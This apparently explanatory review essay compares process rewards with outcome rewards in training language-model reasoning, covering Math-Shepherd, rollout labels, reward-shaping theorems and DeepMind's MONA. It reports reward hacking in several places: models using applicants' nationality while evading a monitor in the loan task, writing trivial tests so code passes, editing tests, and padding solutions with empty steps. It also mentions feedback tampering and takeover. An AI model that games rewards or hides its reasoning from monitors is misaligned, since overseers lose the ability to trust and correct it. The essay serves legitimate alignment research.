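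The main data were 3,528 solutions by eleven models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very difficult expert questions. Three language models voted on whether each solution took a shortcut, and none judged its own work. They flagged 28.3 percent of solutions to competition problems and 37.4 percent of solutions to HLE questions, compared with 2.2 percent for a separate set of textbook-level problems.

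These rates include solutions with wrong answers. The closest equivalent to trace error is the share of correct answers that relied on a shortcut, which ranged from 8.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1 percent for the much older GPT-4.1. It was 21.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and 23.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

Ren and colleagues checked their detector against 300 solutions labeled by experts with PhDs. It agreed with the experts about 75 percent of the time, missing 39 percent of the shortcuts the experts had found and flagging 17 percent of the solutions they considered clean. The researchers conclude that their rates are lower bounds. This doesn't necessarily follow, because false alarms can outnumber misses where shortcuts are rare. However, the estimates rose in all three subjects when the researchers corrected the results of an earlier, single-model detector for how they had chosen the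 300 solutions.

A shortcut also need not contain a wrong step. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root of the product and tested nearby numbers until it found them. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaced the intended number theory with a search. A number has only one prime factorization, though, so the answer was certain, and a labeler following OpenAI's instructions could reasonably have approved every step. When Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on solutions with correct answers, it found no error in 15 percent of those with shortcuts and flagged an error in 53 percent of those without. Their results are therefore better evidence about whether benchmarks test the intended skill than about how often reasoning is unsound.

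They suspect that reinforcement learning on final answers encourages shortcuts, because guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up, but they did not test this with a training experiment. The shortcut rate did not fall consistently across model versions. Again including wrong answers, it fell from 49.5 to 37.0 percent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. For Claude Opus, it fell to 20.4 percent with version 4.7, then rose to 35.2 percent with version 4.8.

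Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, use a measure closer to DeepMind's. They collected 237 solutions to HLE physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and looked for the first false step in each. Physicists read about three-quarters of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained an error, a trace error of about 16 percent.

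Most of these errors did not matter to the argument. Eight were errors that the models corrected or made while exploring an approach, seven were in side claims, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the conclusion. Only two of the 154 correct answers lacked a valid argument. In one, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude was a different quantity in the question. The frequency does go down, because the mute adds mass.

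Other evidence suggests that trace error overstates the number of answers reached by luck. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that models do not use most of their erroneous steps to derive the final answer. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models examined one model's solutions to a 2026 mathematics competition. The panel found an average of about one defect in solutions with correct answers, but only 0.17 fatal defects, compared with 2.31 fatal defects in solutions with wrong answers.

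However, automatic judgments of this kind are uncertain. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models of widely varying ability to find the flawed solutions among those with correct answers. The models averaged 0.59 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and 0.60 when they were also told the correct answer. Ye and colleagues relied on Claude's judgment to estimate that 26 percent of correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter math model had flawed reasoning, so their estimate warrants caution.

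Models differ widely in how often their correct answers come with correct proofs. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 people with experience at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad to grade proofs. On problems with checkable answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8 percent and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30 percent when a correct proof was also required. This standard is stricter than DeepMind's, though, because a proof can fail for leaving a gap.

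A model trained only on valid solutions can still reason badly on unfamiliar problems. Puduppully and colleagues trained another small model on valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations, and used a program to check every step it wrote. On problems like those in training, nearly all correct answers had valid reasoning. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6 percent of correct answers had invalid reasoning. More than half of these invalid solutions had correct arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, much like adding boxes to pens. The rate is probably higher than it would be for ordinary problems, because every answer was a whole number from 0 to 22, which made it easier to be right by chance. Always answering 0 would have been right about 15 percent of the time.

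There is less evidence from outside mathematics, but it fits DeepMind's warning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model by rewarding correct answers on 40 varied tasks, many of them outside mathematics. They tested whether cutting the reasoning short changed the model's answer, and whether another model could get the answer from the reasoning alone. During training, the reasoning came to affect the answer less on 19 tasks, and on 17 it became less sufficient for the other model to get the answer. In a matrix-manipulation task, the written reasoning often shrank to a vague plan. Training the model to imitate a small set of good solutions before reinforcement learning improved both measures, which matches the benefit DeepMind saw from starting with human solutions.

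In programming, the outcome check can be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public sets of programming tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which 25 to 28.5 percent of the audited tasks accepted at least one incorrect program. Running more rollouts would not average out this error, because the same wrong program passes every time. Rollout labels computed from these tests would give high scores to any step that reliably leads to that program.

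## Math-Shepherd: labeling a step by whether it leads to the right answer

DeepMind's reward model was trained on answer checks and learned to score steps as a side effect. In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang and colleagues, at Peking University, DeepSeek and elsewhere, derived step labels directly from answers. They used rollout labels, which rate a step by "its potential to deduce the correct answer". The resulting reward model picked right answers more often than an ORM did, without any human step labels. Jia and colleagues later worked out that a policy trained to completion on this kind of label learns, at best, what an answer check would have taught it.

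### From continuations to labels

The method borrows from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to estimate how good a position is by playing on from it many times. For each step, the completer continues the solution from that point N times, and a program checks the final answers.

Wang and colleagues describe two ways of turning the N answers into a label:

- **Hard label:** 1 if at least one continuation reaches the known answer, and 0 if none does.
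- **Soft label:** the number of continuations that reach the known answer, divided by N.

An invented example shows how these labels can differ from a person's. The problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 5. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, but this counts the 10 multiples of 10 twice, so the answer is 60. Suppose two solutions begin as follows, and the completer writes eight continuations of each:

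- "There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, so 70 numbers qualify." This is false. Five continuations notice the double counting, subtract 10 and answer 60. The other three answer 70.
- "The numbers that don't qualify are those with no factor in common with 100 except 1, so the answer is 100 − φ(100)." This is true. Euler's function φ counts exactly those numbers, and φ(100) is 40. But the completer doesn't know how to calculate φ, and all eight continuations fail.

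The false step gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.625, while the true step gets 0 for both. A person judging the steps would call the false one bad and the true one good.

A better completer would fix only one of these mistakes. It could calculate φ(100), so the true step would get a high label. But it would also correct the double counting more often, which would raise the false step's label even further. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the noise in rollout labels mainly to the completer's limitations, since a reward model trained on those labels estimates the completer's chance of success. That explains why good steps get low labels, but it doesn't fully explain why bad steps get high ones, because a perfect completer would recover from every recoverable mistake. A step can also get credit when a random rollout reaches the correct answer by an invalid route, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement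 Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out.

Hard labels are especially lenient. If each of N continuations succeeds with probability q, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Steps with q = 0.9 and q = 0.5 will usually have soft labels that are far apart, but with eight continuations the q = 0.5 step still gets a hard label of 1 in 99.6 percent of cases. Even a step with q = 0.1 gets a 1 more than half the time.

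### Results and agreement with people

Wang and colleagues had models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each write 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH. After removing duplicates, they had about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The completer, a small mathematics model called LLemma-7B, wrote eight continuations for each step. They trained the PRM on the hard labels because these fit easily into ordinary language model training. The PRM only has to predict one of two tokens, meaning "has potential" or "no potential". Using soft labels instead made no substantial difference to its performance.

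They then tested the PRM by best-of-N selection with 256 solutions per problem, scoring each solution by its lowest-rated step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models that wrote the solutions:

| Solutions written by | Test | Majority vote | ORM | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
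| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

On MATH, a PRM trained on the rollout labels also outperformed one trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labeled dataset. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to their dataset being four times as large and to PRM800K consisting of GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open models they tested. They say the effect of label noise remains undetermined, so the result doesn't show that the rollout labels themselves were better.

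Unlike OpenAI in 2023, Wang and colleagues also used their PRM for reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of each step. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH, compared with 81.8 and 31.3 percent after training against an ORM. However, when the PRM was used to choose among the PRM-trained model's solutions to MATH problems, accuracy was 41.1 percent, slightly below the 42.3 percent from majority voting. Wang and colleagues suspect that the PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model.

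Math-Shepherd compares its labels with human annotations of 160 steps from GSM8K. The best hard labels agreed 86 percent of the time, so they got about 22 steps wrong. Two older automatic methods, which compared steps with reference solutions, reached at most 75.6 percent. But the 86 percent figure came from a 70-billion-parameter completer that wrote four continuations of solutions to grade-school problems. The training labels came from a completer a tenth of that size that wrote eight continuations, mostly of solutions to harder problems. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 160 steps were sound, because if nearly all of them were, a program that approved every step would also have done well.

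Hard labels agreed less with human labels when the completer wrote more than four continuations, and Wang and colleagues suggest that bad steps were getting positive labels. A single continuation that recovers from the error is enough to earn a bad step a positive hard label, and more attempts make a recovery more likely. Soft labels came closer to the human ones as the number of continuations grew. Larger completers also produced better labels, and labels were markedly worse when the researchers trained the completer without the problems that the 160 steps came from. This weakens the claim that process supervision can reach tasks where nobody can check an outcome, because rollout labels need a known answer and seem to work best where the completer has seen the problem before.

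These tests count right answers and don't measure trace error, but one published example suggests that the PRM could miss wrong reasoning. In a problem from a Hungarian school exam, an arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and the sum of its first six terms equals the sum of its first seven. The task is to find the 13th term. Wang and colleagues show the solution their PRM chose out of 256 and present it as correct. Its answer, −18, is right, but its second step gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the difference between neighboring terms. The correct sum is 108 + 15d. The PRM scored this step 0.85. The mistake need not affect the answer, because the two sums are equal only if the seventh term, 18 + 6d, is zero, so d is −3 whatever the first six terms add up to. This is a single case, but the researchers chose it to show how well the PRM finds errors.

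### What the best policy looks like

In reinforcement learning, the value of a partial solution is the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from there. The Q-function gives that chance after a particular next step, so a soft label estimates the Q-function. The advantage of a step is the Q-function minus the value before the step, which is how much the step changed the chance of success.

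Jia and colleagues prove in their Theorem 6 that using the advantage under any completer, even a poor one, as a step reward does not change which policy is best. A policy's expected total advantage equals its expected outcome reward minus the completer's. The completer's reward is the same whichever policy is being trained, so subtracting it does not change how the policies rank. If the step rewards only approximate the advantage, the trained policy may fall short of the best outcome reward. The possible shortfall grows with the size of the errors, the length of the solution and how poorly the data cover the situations that policies can reach.

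For written reasoning, simple arithmetic shows why this works. Writing a step only adds text, so the value after one step is also the value before the next. Let V_0 be the value at the start, V_h the value after step h, and R the final reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After the last step nothing remains uncertain, so V_H = R. The advantages then add up to

(V_1 − V_0) + (V_2 − V_1) + … + (R − V_{H−1}) = R − V_0.

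All the values in between cancel. Here are three invented solutions to a problem that the completer solves half the time:

| Solution | Value at the start and after each step | Advantages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 1 | +0.25, +0.15, +0.10 | 0.5 |
| Flawed, right answer | 0.5, 0.25, 0.6, 1 | −0.25, +0.35, +0.40 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5, 0.75, 0.6, 0 | +0.25, −0.15, −0.60 | −0.5 |

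The flawed solution loses 0.25 for its bad first step but regains it by recovering, and ends with the same total as the sound one. Every solution with a right answer gets that total, however many mistakes it contains, so maximizing the total does not favor sound reasoning. Perfect advantage labels therefore support the soundness claim no better than an answer check does.

Reinforcement learning researchers have known about this cancellation since at least 1999, when Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding the change in any function of the situation to the reward doesn't change the best policy, provided the function is zero at the end. *TACO* (2026) relies on this result to reward individual steps of agents that use tools. It treats the result as support for the method rather than a guarantee, because the training procedure rescales the rewards and only estimates the values.

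Training on answers alone already provides some of the same information. If several sampled solutions share their first few steps, the fraction that reach the right answer is a rollout estimate for those steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) argues that standard GRPO training with outcome rewards therefore contains implicit step rewards, and questions whether developers need to add explicit ones.

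The cancellation happens only if training adds up the rewards. The incentives claim requires training that doesn't add them up, so that a step gets no reward from what comes later. The flawed first step would then keep its −0.25. But rollout labels violate the claim's other condition, that a step's score must not depend on later events. Suppose a coding agent can pass its tests by editing them, and the completer sometimes does so. A step that opens the test file for editing then raises the completer's success rate and immediately gets a positive advantage. The careless pen solution would also go unpenalized, because adding boxes to pens barely changes a competent completer's success rate and so has an advantage of about zero.

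### Rewarding the success rate itself

Math-Shepherd used the PRM's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, and these scores estimate something closer to the Q-function than to the advantage. Raw success rates don't cancel when training adds them up. In the table above, they total 2.65 for the sound solution (0.75 + 0.9 + 1) and 1.85 for the flawed one. But this total is easy to exploit. A solution that restates the problem six times, with the success rate staying at 0.5, and then gives a wrong answer totals 3.0, which is more than the sound solution gets.

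Padding isn't the only problem. In their Theorem 7, Jia and colleagues construct a case in which every solution has two steps and rewarding the Q-function still leads to the wrong policy. In terms of a math problem, the policy first chooses between approaches A and B. Approach A always gives the right answer if the policy carries it out properly, but the completer always gets its second step wrong. Approach B gives the right answer two-thirds of the time at best, and half the time when the completer carries it out. If the policy makes the best possible second step in each case, the totals are:

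| | Sum of success rates | Sum of advantages | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach A | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Approach B | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 2/3 |

A policy that maximizes the sum of success rates chooses B and loses a third of its right answers. If it maximizes the sum of advantages instead, it chooses A. The difficult but sound step in the counting problem is like A, since the policy might be able to calculate φ(100) even though the completer can't. Labels based on raw success rates can therefore fail both aims, by discouraging a sound approach and lowering accuracy. Jia and colleagues call using these labels as rewards "theoretically incorrect".

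The theorem shows only that such cases exist, and Math-Shepherd's training did improve accuracy. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a worse result with the same kind of labels. The researchers had a completer write eight continuations per step and counted a step as correct if any of them succeeded. They trained a PRM on these labels and added its scores to the reward from answer checks. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 24.9 percent of MATH problems before training and 30.6 percent after training on answer checks alone. With the PRM's scores added, it solved 11.2 percent after one pass through the data, and fewer later. It had learned to write many empty steps, some only a single word or an emoji.

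The labels may not have caused this collapse. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar one when they summed the scores of a PRM trained on human labels. They note that the range of a sum grows with the number of steps, which encourages the policy to add high-scoring steps. Gao and colleagues found a remedy that doesn't change the PRM. They subtract the next step's score from each step's score, so the process rewards from any point onward add up to the current step's score, and extra steps bring no extra reward. This raised accuracy to 30.7 percent, and capping high scores as well raised it to 31.4 percent. Once the policy could no longer exploit the PRM, adding step scores to answer checks improved accuracy by less than a percentage point.

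### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, got much more out of rollouts by deliberately using advantages. They argue that step rewards should help the policy find right answers, rather than mainly measure whether a step is correct, and that a policy may need to write repetitive or "even incorrect" steps along the way. They therefore reward progress, meaning the advantage of a step, and add this to the ordinary outcome reward.

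The effect of rewarding progress depends on which model completes the solution. If the completer is the policy, the extra reward has no effect, because standard training already computes those advantages from the outcomes. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a different model, which they call a prover. A very weak prover fails after any step and a very strong one succeeds after any step, so their success rates don't distinguish one step from another. In their illustration, a strong prover finishes the problem after both a correct and an incorrect step, so both steps get an advantage of zero. When they instead rewarded a strong prover's raw success rate, policies learned to rephrase the question and never solve it, since a strong prover can still solve the problem after a rephrasing.

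They made some provers stronger by letting a model try K times and counting a success if any attempt was right. This turns a success rate of q into 1 − (1 − q)^K, the formula for Math-Shepherd's hard label with K in place of N. In their search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, K = 4 worked best, while K = 32 pushed nearly every step's success rate toward 1. Math-Shepherd's hard labels therefore behave like the success rate of a completer with eight tries, and they become less informative as the completer improves.

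Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models on MATH. Progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 6 percent over training on outcomes alone and made training five to six times as sample-efficient. The smallest prover, with 2 billion parameters, worked best for training both the 2-billion- and the 9-billion-parameter policy. At test time, search guided by progress scores was more than 8 percent more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an ORM.

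Setlur and colleagues attribute these gains to better exploration. When a solution fails, an answer check counts against every step in it, including the good ones, while a progress reward still encourages the steps that brought the prover closer to the answer. Because of this, the policies also solved hard problems that the starting model had missed in 256 attempts. Progress rewards do help models reach right answers, which is what they were designed for. Setlur and colleagues meant to improve on outcome rewards while keeping the outcome as the standard.

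### When step rewards preserve the best outcome

Advantages are not the only step rewards that lead to the best outcome. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) stated the general condition in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* At every point, each action that is best according to the total process reward must also be among the best according to the outcome. Any policy optimal for the process reward is then also optimal for the outcome.

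This condition is compatible with rewarding sound reasoning. When a sound and a flawed solution both end correctly, they have the same outcome, so a process reward can favor the sound one without violating the condition. Advantages also satisfy the condition, but they don't favor the sound solution over the flawed one. A conflict arises only where bad behavior produces a better measured outcome, as in DeepMind's example of an assistant that manipulates its users. There, the condition requires the process reward to favor the manipulation. The incentives claim requires the opposite, so a process reward that supports the incentives claim must fail the condition in such cases.

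Wu and colleagues tested how step rewards change behavior in a small game. A model has to guess a hidden target and can first pay for clues from unreliable tools. Models rewarded for the final result behaved most like an optimal planner. Those rewarded for the immediate progress from each clue behaved most like a rule that looks only one step ahead. Models trained with a step reward that met the researchers' condition again resembled the planner. The contrast between outcome and one-step rewards also appeared in a small pretrained language model that read the rules in ordinary language.

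The researchers also varied how much credit an action received for later progress, from none (0) to all (1). The models switched from resembling the one-step rule to resembling the planner when this setting was between 0.5 and 0.7. On the test situations, violations of the condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95. The incentives claim requires a setting of 0, where any foresight has to come from the score itself. A human who approves a step can supply that foresight by judging where the step is likely to lead. Rollouts supply it by continuing from the step and using the result, which brings the consequences back into the score. Wu and colleagues used small tasks and wrote the scoring rules by hand, so their results don't show how a policy would respond to the errors of a trained PRM.

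### Training that stops short of the optimum

Theorems 6 and 7 describe the best possible policy, which no real training run reaches. A defender of rollout labels could reply that the labels should be judged by how they change a policy during training. Early in training, the change is often good. If the policy is about as capable as the completer, it recovers from the flawed first step in the table only a quarter of the time, compared with a starting rate of one half. That step therefore loses reward on average, so training makes it rarer.

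But Wen and colleagues proved that training on answer checks also favors sound reasoning wherever such reasoning succeeds more often. They say their theory covers the training problems and does not guarantee that the effect carries over to others. Setlur and colleagues' results suggest that rollout labels can produce this effect faster. However, these labels don't discourage mistakes that leave the completer's chance of success unchanged, such as adding boxes to pens. The effect also weakens as the policy gets better at recovering from its mistakes.

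Developers often add a penalty to keep a policy close to its starting model, as Wang and colleagues did. Jia and colleagues give the standard form of the resulting optimum, in which the policy produces each solution with a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(R/β). Here π_ref is the solution's probability under the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Replacing R with the sum of advantages, R − V_0, multiplies every solution's weight by the same constant, so the probabilities don't change. Sound and flawed solutions with right answers also have their weights multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same as in the starting model.

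Suppose 45 percent of the starting model's solutions to a problem are sound and correct, 5 percent are flawed but correct, and 50 percent are wrong. With β = 0.5, these shares become about 79, 9 and 12 percent. The policy gives many more right answers, but its trace error on that problem is still 10 percent. Stopping short of the unrestricted optimum in this way preserves whatever soundness the starting model had. This fits DeepMind's finding that a model that first imitated human solutions kept a low trace error when it was then trained on answer checks.

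### What a reward model may learn instead

A second reply is more promising. The policy is trained on the scores of a PRM rather than directly on the rollout labels, and the PRM may learn something better than its labels. Predicting exactly when a completer will recover from a false statement would require detailed information about that completer. Detecting that the statement is false may be easier, and false statements do tend to lower the success rate. DeepMind's ORM shows that something like this can happen, because its scores matched human step labels better than they matched the answer labels it was trained on.

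Researchers disagree about whether a PRM should learn to estimate the chance of a correct final answer or the correctness of each step. Gadetsky and colleagues use the second definition but note that some of the literature uses the first. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explicitly uses the first and does not give steps their own correctness labels. For a PRM with that goal, a drift toward scoring steps by their soundness would be an error to correct.

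*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead defines labels by soundness, so every step from the first logical error onward counts as erroneous. The flawed solution in the table would therefore stay labeled as erroneous to the end, even though its success rate climbs from 0.25 back to 1. This rules out the recovery that makes advantages cancel. But the reward model still learns from outcomes, so a flawed solution with a right answer would presumably train it to treat the solution as error-free.

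*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* provides the best evidence for the second reply. It treats correctness as an intrinsic property of a step and rollout labels as noisy measurements of that property. During training, its method corrects the initial labels by combining them with the PRM's own confidence. The resulting PRMs were much better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones. Their average F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was up to 27 percentage points higher than that of PRMs trained on the noisy labels, and comparable to that of strong judges such as GPT-4o.

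A PRM that starts from rollouts can therefore get closer to judging the reasoning itself. The size of the improvement also shows how far short of that goal ordinary training on rollout labels had left PRMs. Alibaba's Qwen team had measured this gap by comparing rollout labels with human and judge labels. Since rollouts supply only answers, the correction has to come from what the model has already learned about sound reasoning. It works only if the PRM can detect a bad step that was labeled good. The Hungarian exam solution, in which a wrong sum scored 0.85, shows that it may not.

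## DeepMind's loan application test: approval from a model against approval from rollouts

Math problems are a poor test of the incentives claim, because a model cannot tamper with the answer key to an old competition problem. So Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built tasks in which ordinary reinforcement learning does lead to reward hacking, and tried to prevent it with their training method, MONA. In a task about loan applications, MONA prevented the hack when approval for a step came from a language model, but not when it was computed from rollouts.

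### From the tampering argument to MONA

A system tampers when it corrupts its own feedback to get a better score. Uesato and colleagues worried about cases ranging from an assistant that nudges its users' preferences to a system that gains enough power to take over the feedback procedure. They included removing the incentive to tamper among the motivations for process feedback that nobody had yet tested.

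MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Suppose a task has T steps and the model is choosing its action at step i. The two kinds of training favor the action that maximizes different quantities:

- **Ordinary reinforcement learning:** r_i plus the expected sum of all later rewards, r_{i+1} + … + r_T.
- **MONA:** r_i + A_i, where A_i is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

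In ordinary training, a model learns to plan ahead because later rewards reinforce earlier steps. Under MONA, the overseer has to supply that foresight, so the model learns long plans only as far as the overseer can see why each step is useful.

In Theorem 3.1, Farquhar and colleagues describe how MONA changes a model's incentives, drawing the task as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A model has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts toward the action. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later situation and reward. Under MONA, they run only through the action's immediate result, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA-trained model therefore has no incentive to use an action to set up a higher score later, though it still has an incentive to make the action look better than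 it is.

The theorem assumes that no arrow leads from later events to the approval, so the overseer has to judge an action without observing its consequences. The overseer may still work hard to forecast them, for example by commissioning research or asking the model to explain its action. In their blog post on the method, Farquhar and colleagues exclude "synthetic process rewards which are reverse-engineered from outcomes". The paper's rule excludes Math-Shepherd and two other automatic labeling methods, AlphaMath and GLoRe.

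### The loan experiment

The test trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. The model first read a loan application and summarized the relevant factors. It then accepted or rejected the application based only on that summary. The developers wanted decisions that ignored the applicant's nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that ignoring nationality would reduce a model's reward. They generated applicants at random and labeled each one "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise. They then flipped 30 percent of the labels and assigned nationalities to match the final labels, Welsh for "accept" and English for "reject". Nationality therefore predicted the label every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. A decision earned 1 if it matched the label and −1 if it did not, so the best average reward without using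 nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The monitor, a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, rated from 0 to 10 how much each summary mentioned or alluded to nationality, and the penalty was a tenth of that rating. Ordinary training and MONA used the same penalties and the same decision rewards. They differed only in that ordinary training also counted the decision's reward toward the summary.

That difference is enough to change which summaries training favors. Under MONA, a neutral summary and one that lets nationality influence the decision without the monitor noticing both earn 0. Under ordinary training, the neutral summary leads to a total of at most 0.4, while the other can lead to 1. The second summary could keep its advantage even if the monitor noticed. If the monitor rated it 5, the rating for text from which a reader could easily infer nationality, a perfect decision would still bring the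 total to 0.5.

Over five runs of each method, models from ordinary training scored well above 0.4, and MONA models scored close to 0.4. Average penalties stayed below 0.002 for both, so the monitor did not distinguish between them. To check what the decisions depended on, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. This greatly reduced the scores of the models from ordinary training but did not change those of the MONA models.

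DeepMind then kept MONA's one-step training but replaced the monitor's rating with a rollout. A frozen model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The trained model began using nationality again.

| Training | Approval of the summary | Does the later decision's reward count toward the summary? | Did nationality affect decisions? |
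|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Model's rating | Yes | Yes |
| MONA | Model's rating | No | No |
| MONA | Result of a frozen model's decision | Only through the rollout | Yes |

MONA's success with the model's rating is little evidence of how good the rating was. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded mentions of nationality. Ordinary training still produced a model that used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers suspect that Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality in such decisions. In a related experiment, *Do models say what they learn?* trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on biased loan decisions. The model's decisions came to depend entirely on attributes such as nationality or gender, which its written reasoning rarely cited as factors.

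The monitor's rating in the loan experiment was therefore harmless because it contained no information about whether the loan decision would be right, not because the monitor recognized the hack. This is encouraging for judge labels, since a judge can miss a problem without creating an incentive for it. But the result does not show that a judge can tell good steps from bad ones.

### Where rollouts let the outcome back in

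Freezing the completer removes the incentive for the model in training to coordinate with its own later behavior, because a different model takes the later steps. But the model in training can still learn to write steps that lead the frozen model to a high-scoring result. In terms of Theorem 3.1, the rollout adds a path from the action through a simulated future to the approval, which gives the model in training an incentive to control that future.

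Another check suggests that this requires little coordination. Farquhar and colleagues gave summaries from ordinary training to a frozen Gemini model and compared its rewards with those of the trained model. The difference was small early in training, so the summaries already worked on a model that had never learned to use them. The trained model gained a large advantage from making the decision itself only later.

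Math-Shepherd's labels come from the same kind of rollout, but the policy learns from a reward model that predicts those labels. If the predictions are accurate, the policy has the same incentive, although the reward model may miss unusual routes to a right answer. The loan experiment used the rollout result directly, so it did not test the effect of adding a reward model.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six kinds of approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

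1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action is, given that the model will continue.
3. The overseer asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment, and the result determines the approval.
5. The model in training finishes the task in a simulator.
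6. The approval uses the final reward from the real task, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

Rollout labels from a separate completer belong with the fourth kind, and rollouts from the policy itself are close to the fifth. A judge label usually belongs with the second, depending on the judge and the question it is asked. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary would lead to a high score and bid accordingly, without mentioning that the summary does this by using nationality. A very capable judge could do the same if asked how likely a step is to succeed. It is safer to ask the judge whether the step is sound than to ask it to forecast the score.

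Rollouts do have a performance advantage. If the approval is an expert's expected future reward, then r_i + A_i is the Q-function, which a soft rollout label estimates. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a policy that maximizes the Q-function at every step earns at least as much reward on average as the expert. If the expert is optimal, so is the trained policy. Raw success rates can therefore lead to improvement when training optimizes each step separately, even though they can favor the wrong approach when training adds them up. However, this improvement is in the same reward that the developers distrust, and the policy that maximizes that reward in the loan task uses nationality.

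### Good step rewards, added up

The loan experiment also shows that step rewards can fail because of how training uses them. Ordinary training and MONA received identical feedback on every summary, but only ordinary training led to the hack. Developers can use process-based feedback and still pass later rewards back to earlier steps. In the discussion of the MONA blog post, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, distinguished the feedback itself from how training uses it.

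A coding task, run ten times with each method, gave the same result. The model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and another model rated whether they were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. It then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. Farquhar and colleagues found that with ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

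Replacing the model's ratings with human ones would not fix this. A person who rated those ten tests for correctness would also have approved them. Even if people rated every step, an early step could change what later raters saw or preferred, and training on the sum of the scores would reward that step for raising the later ones. Farquhar and colleagues say that standard reinforcement learning with step rewards favors a process that looks good and achieves a high outcome reward. A PRM trained on human labels therefore does not support the incentives claim if developers add up its scores in the usual way.

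In the coding task, the models tried the hacks during training under both methods, which is evidence against the explanation that the MONA model never tried them. In a grid-based game, the researchers also started MONA training from a policy that always hacked. The policy unlearned the behavior, which suggests that MONA changed what was rewarded as well as what the model explored.

### What one-step training costs

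Developers who use MONA give up good strategies as well as bad ones when the overseer cannot understand them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

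Byrnes expects the loss in performance to become much larger for very capable systems. He imagines an AI designing an airplane and proposing to email a bolt supplier to ask what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be exactly the right question, but an auditor who has not followed the whole project cannot tell. Since the AI is trained only to pass the audit, the auditor would have to pick the useful proposal out of thousands that look just as reasonable. An AI could also ask for information it already had, because a question that looks sensible scores well whether or not the AI needs the answer.

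Shah was more optimistic about a simpler case, an agent that books a restaurant table. In the discussion of the blog post, he wrote that an overseer might wrongly approve a click on the menu, but could then approve going back. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient rather than useless. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which would prevent many simple mistakes. That does not answer Byrnes's objection about long projects, where a mistake may be invisible for months.

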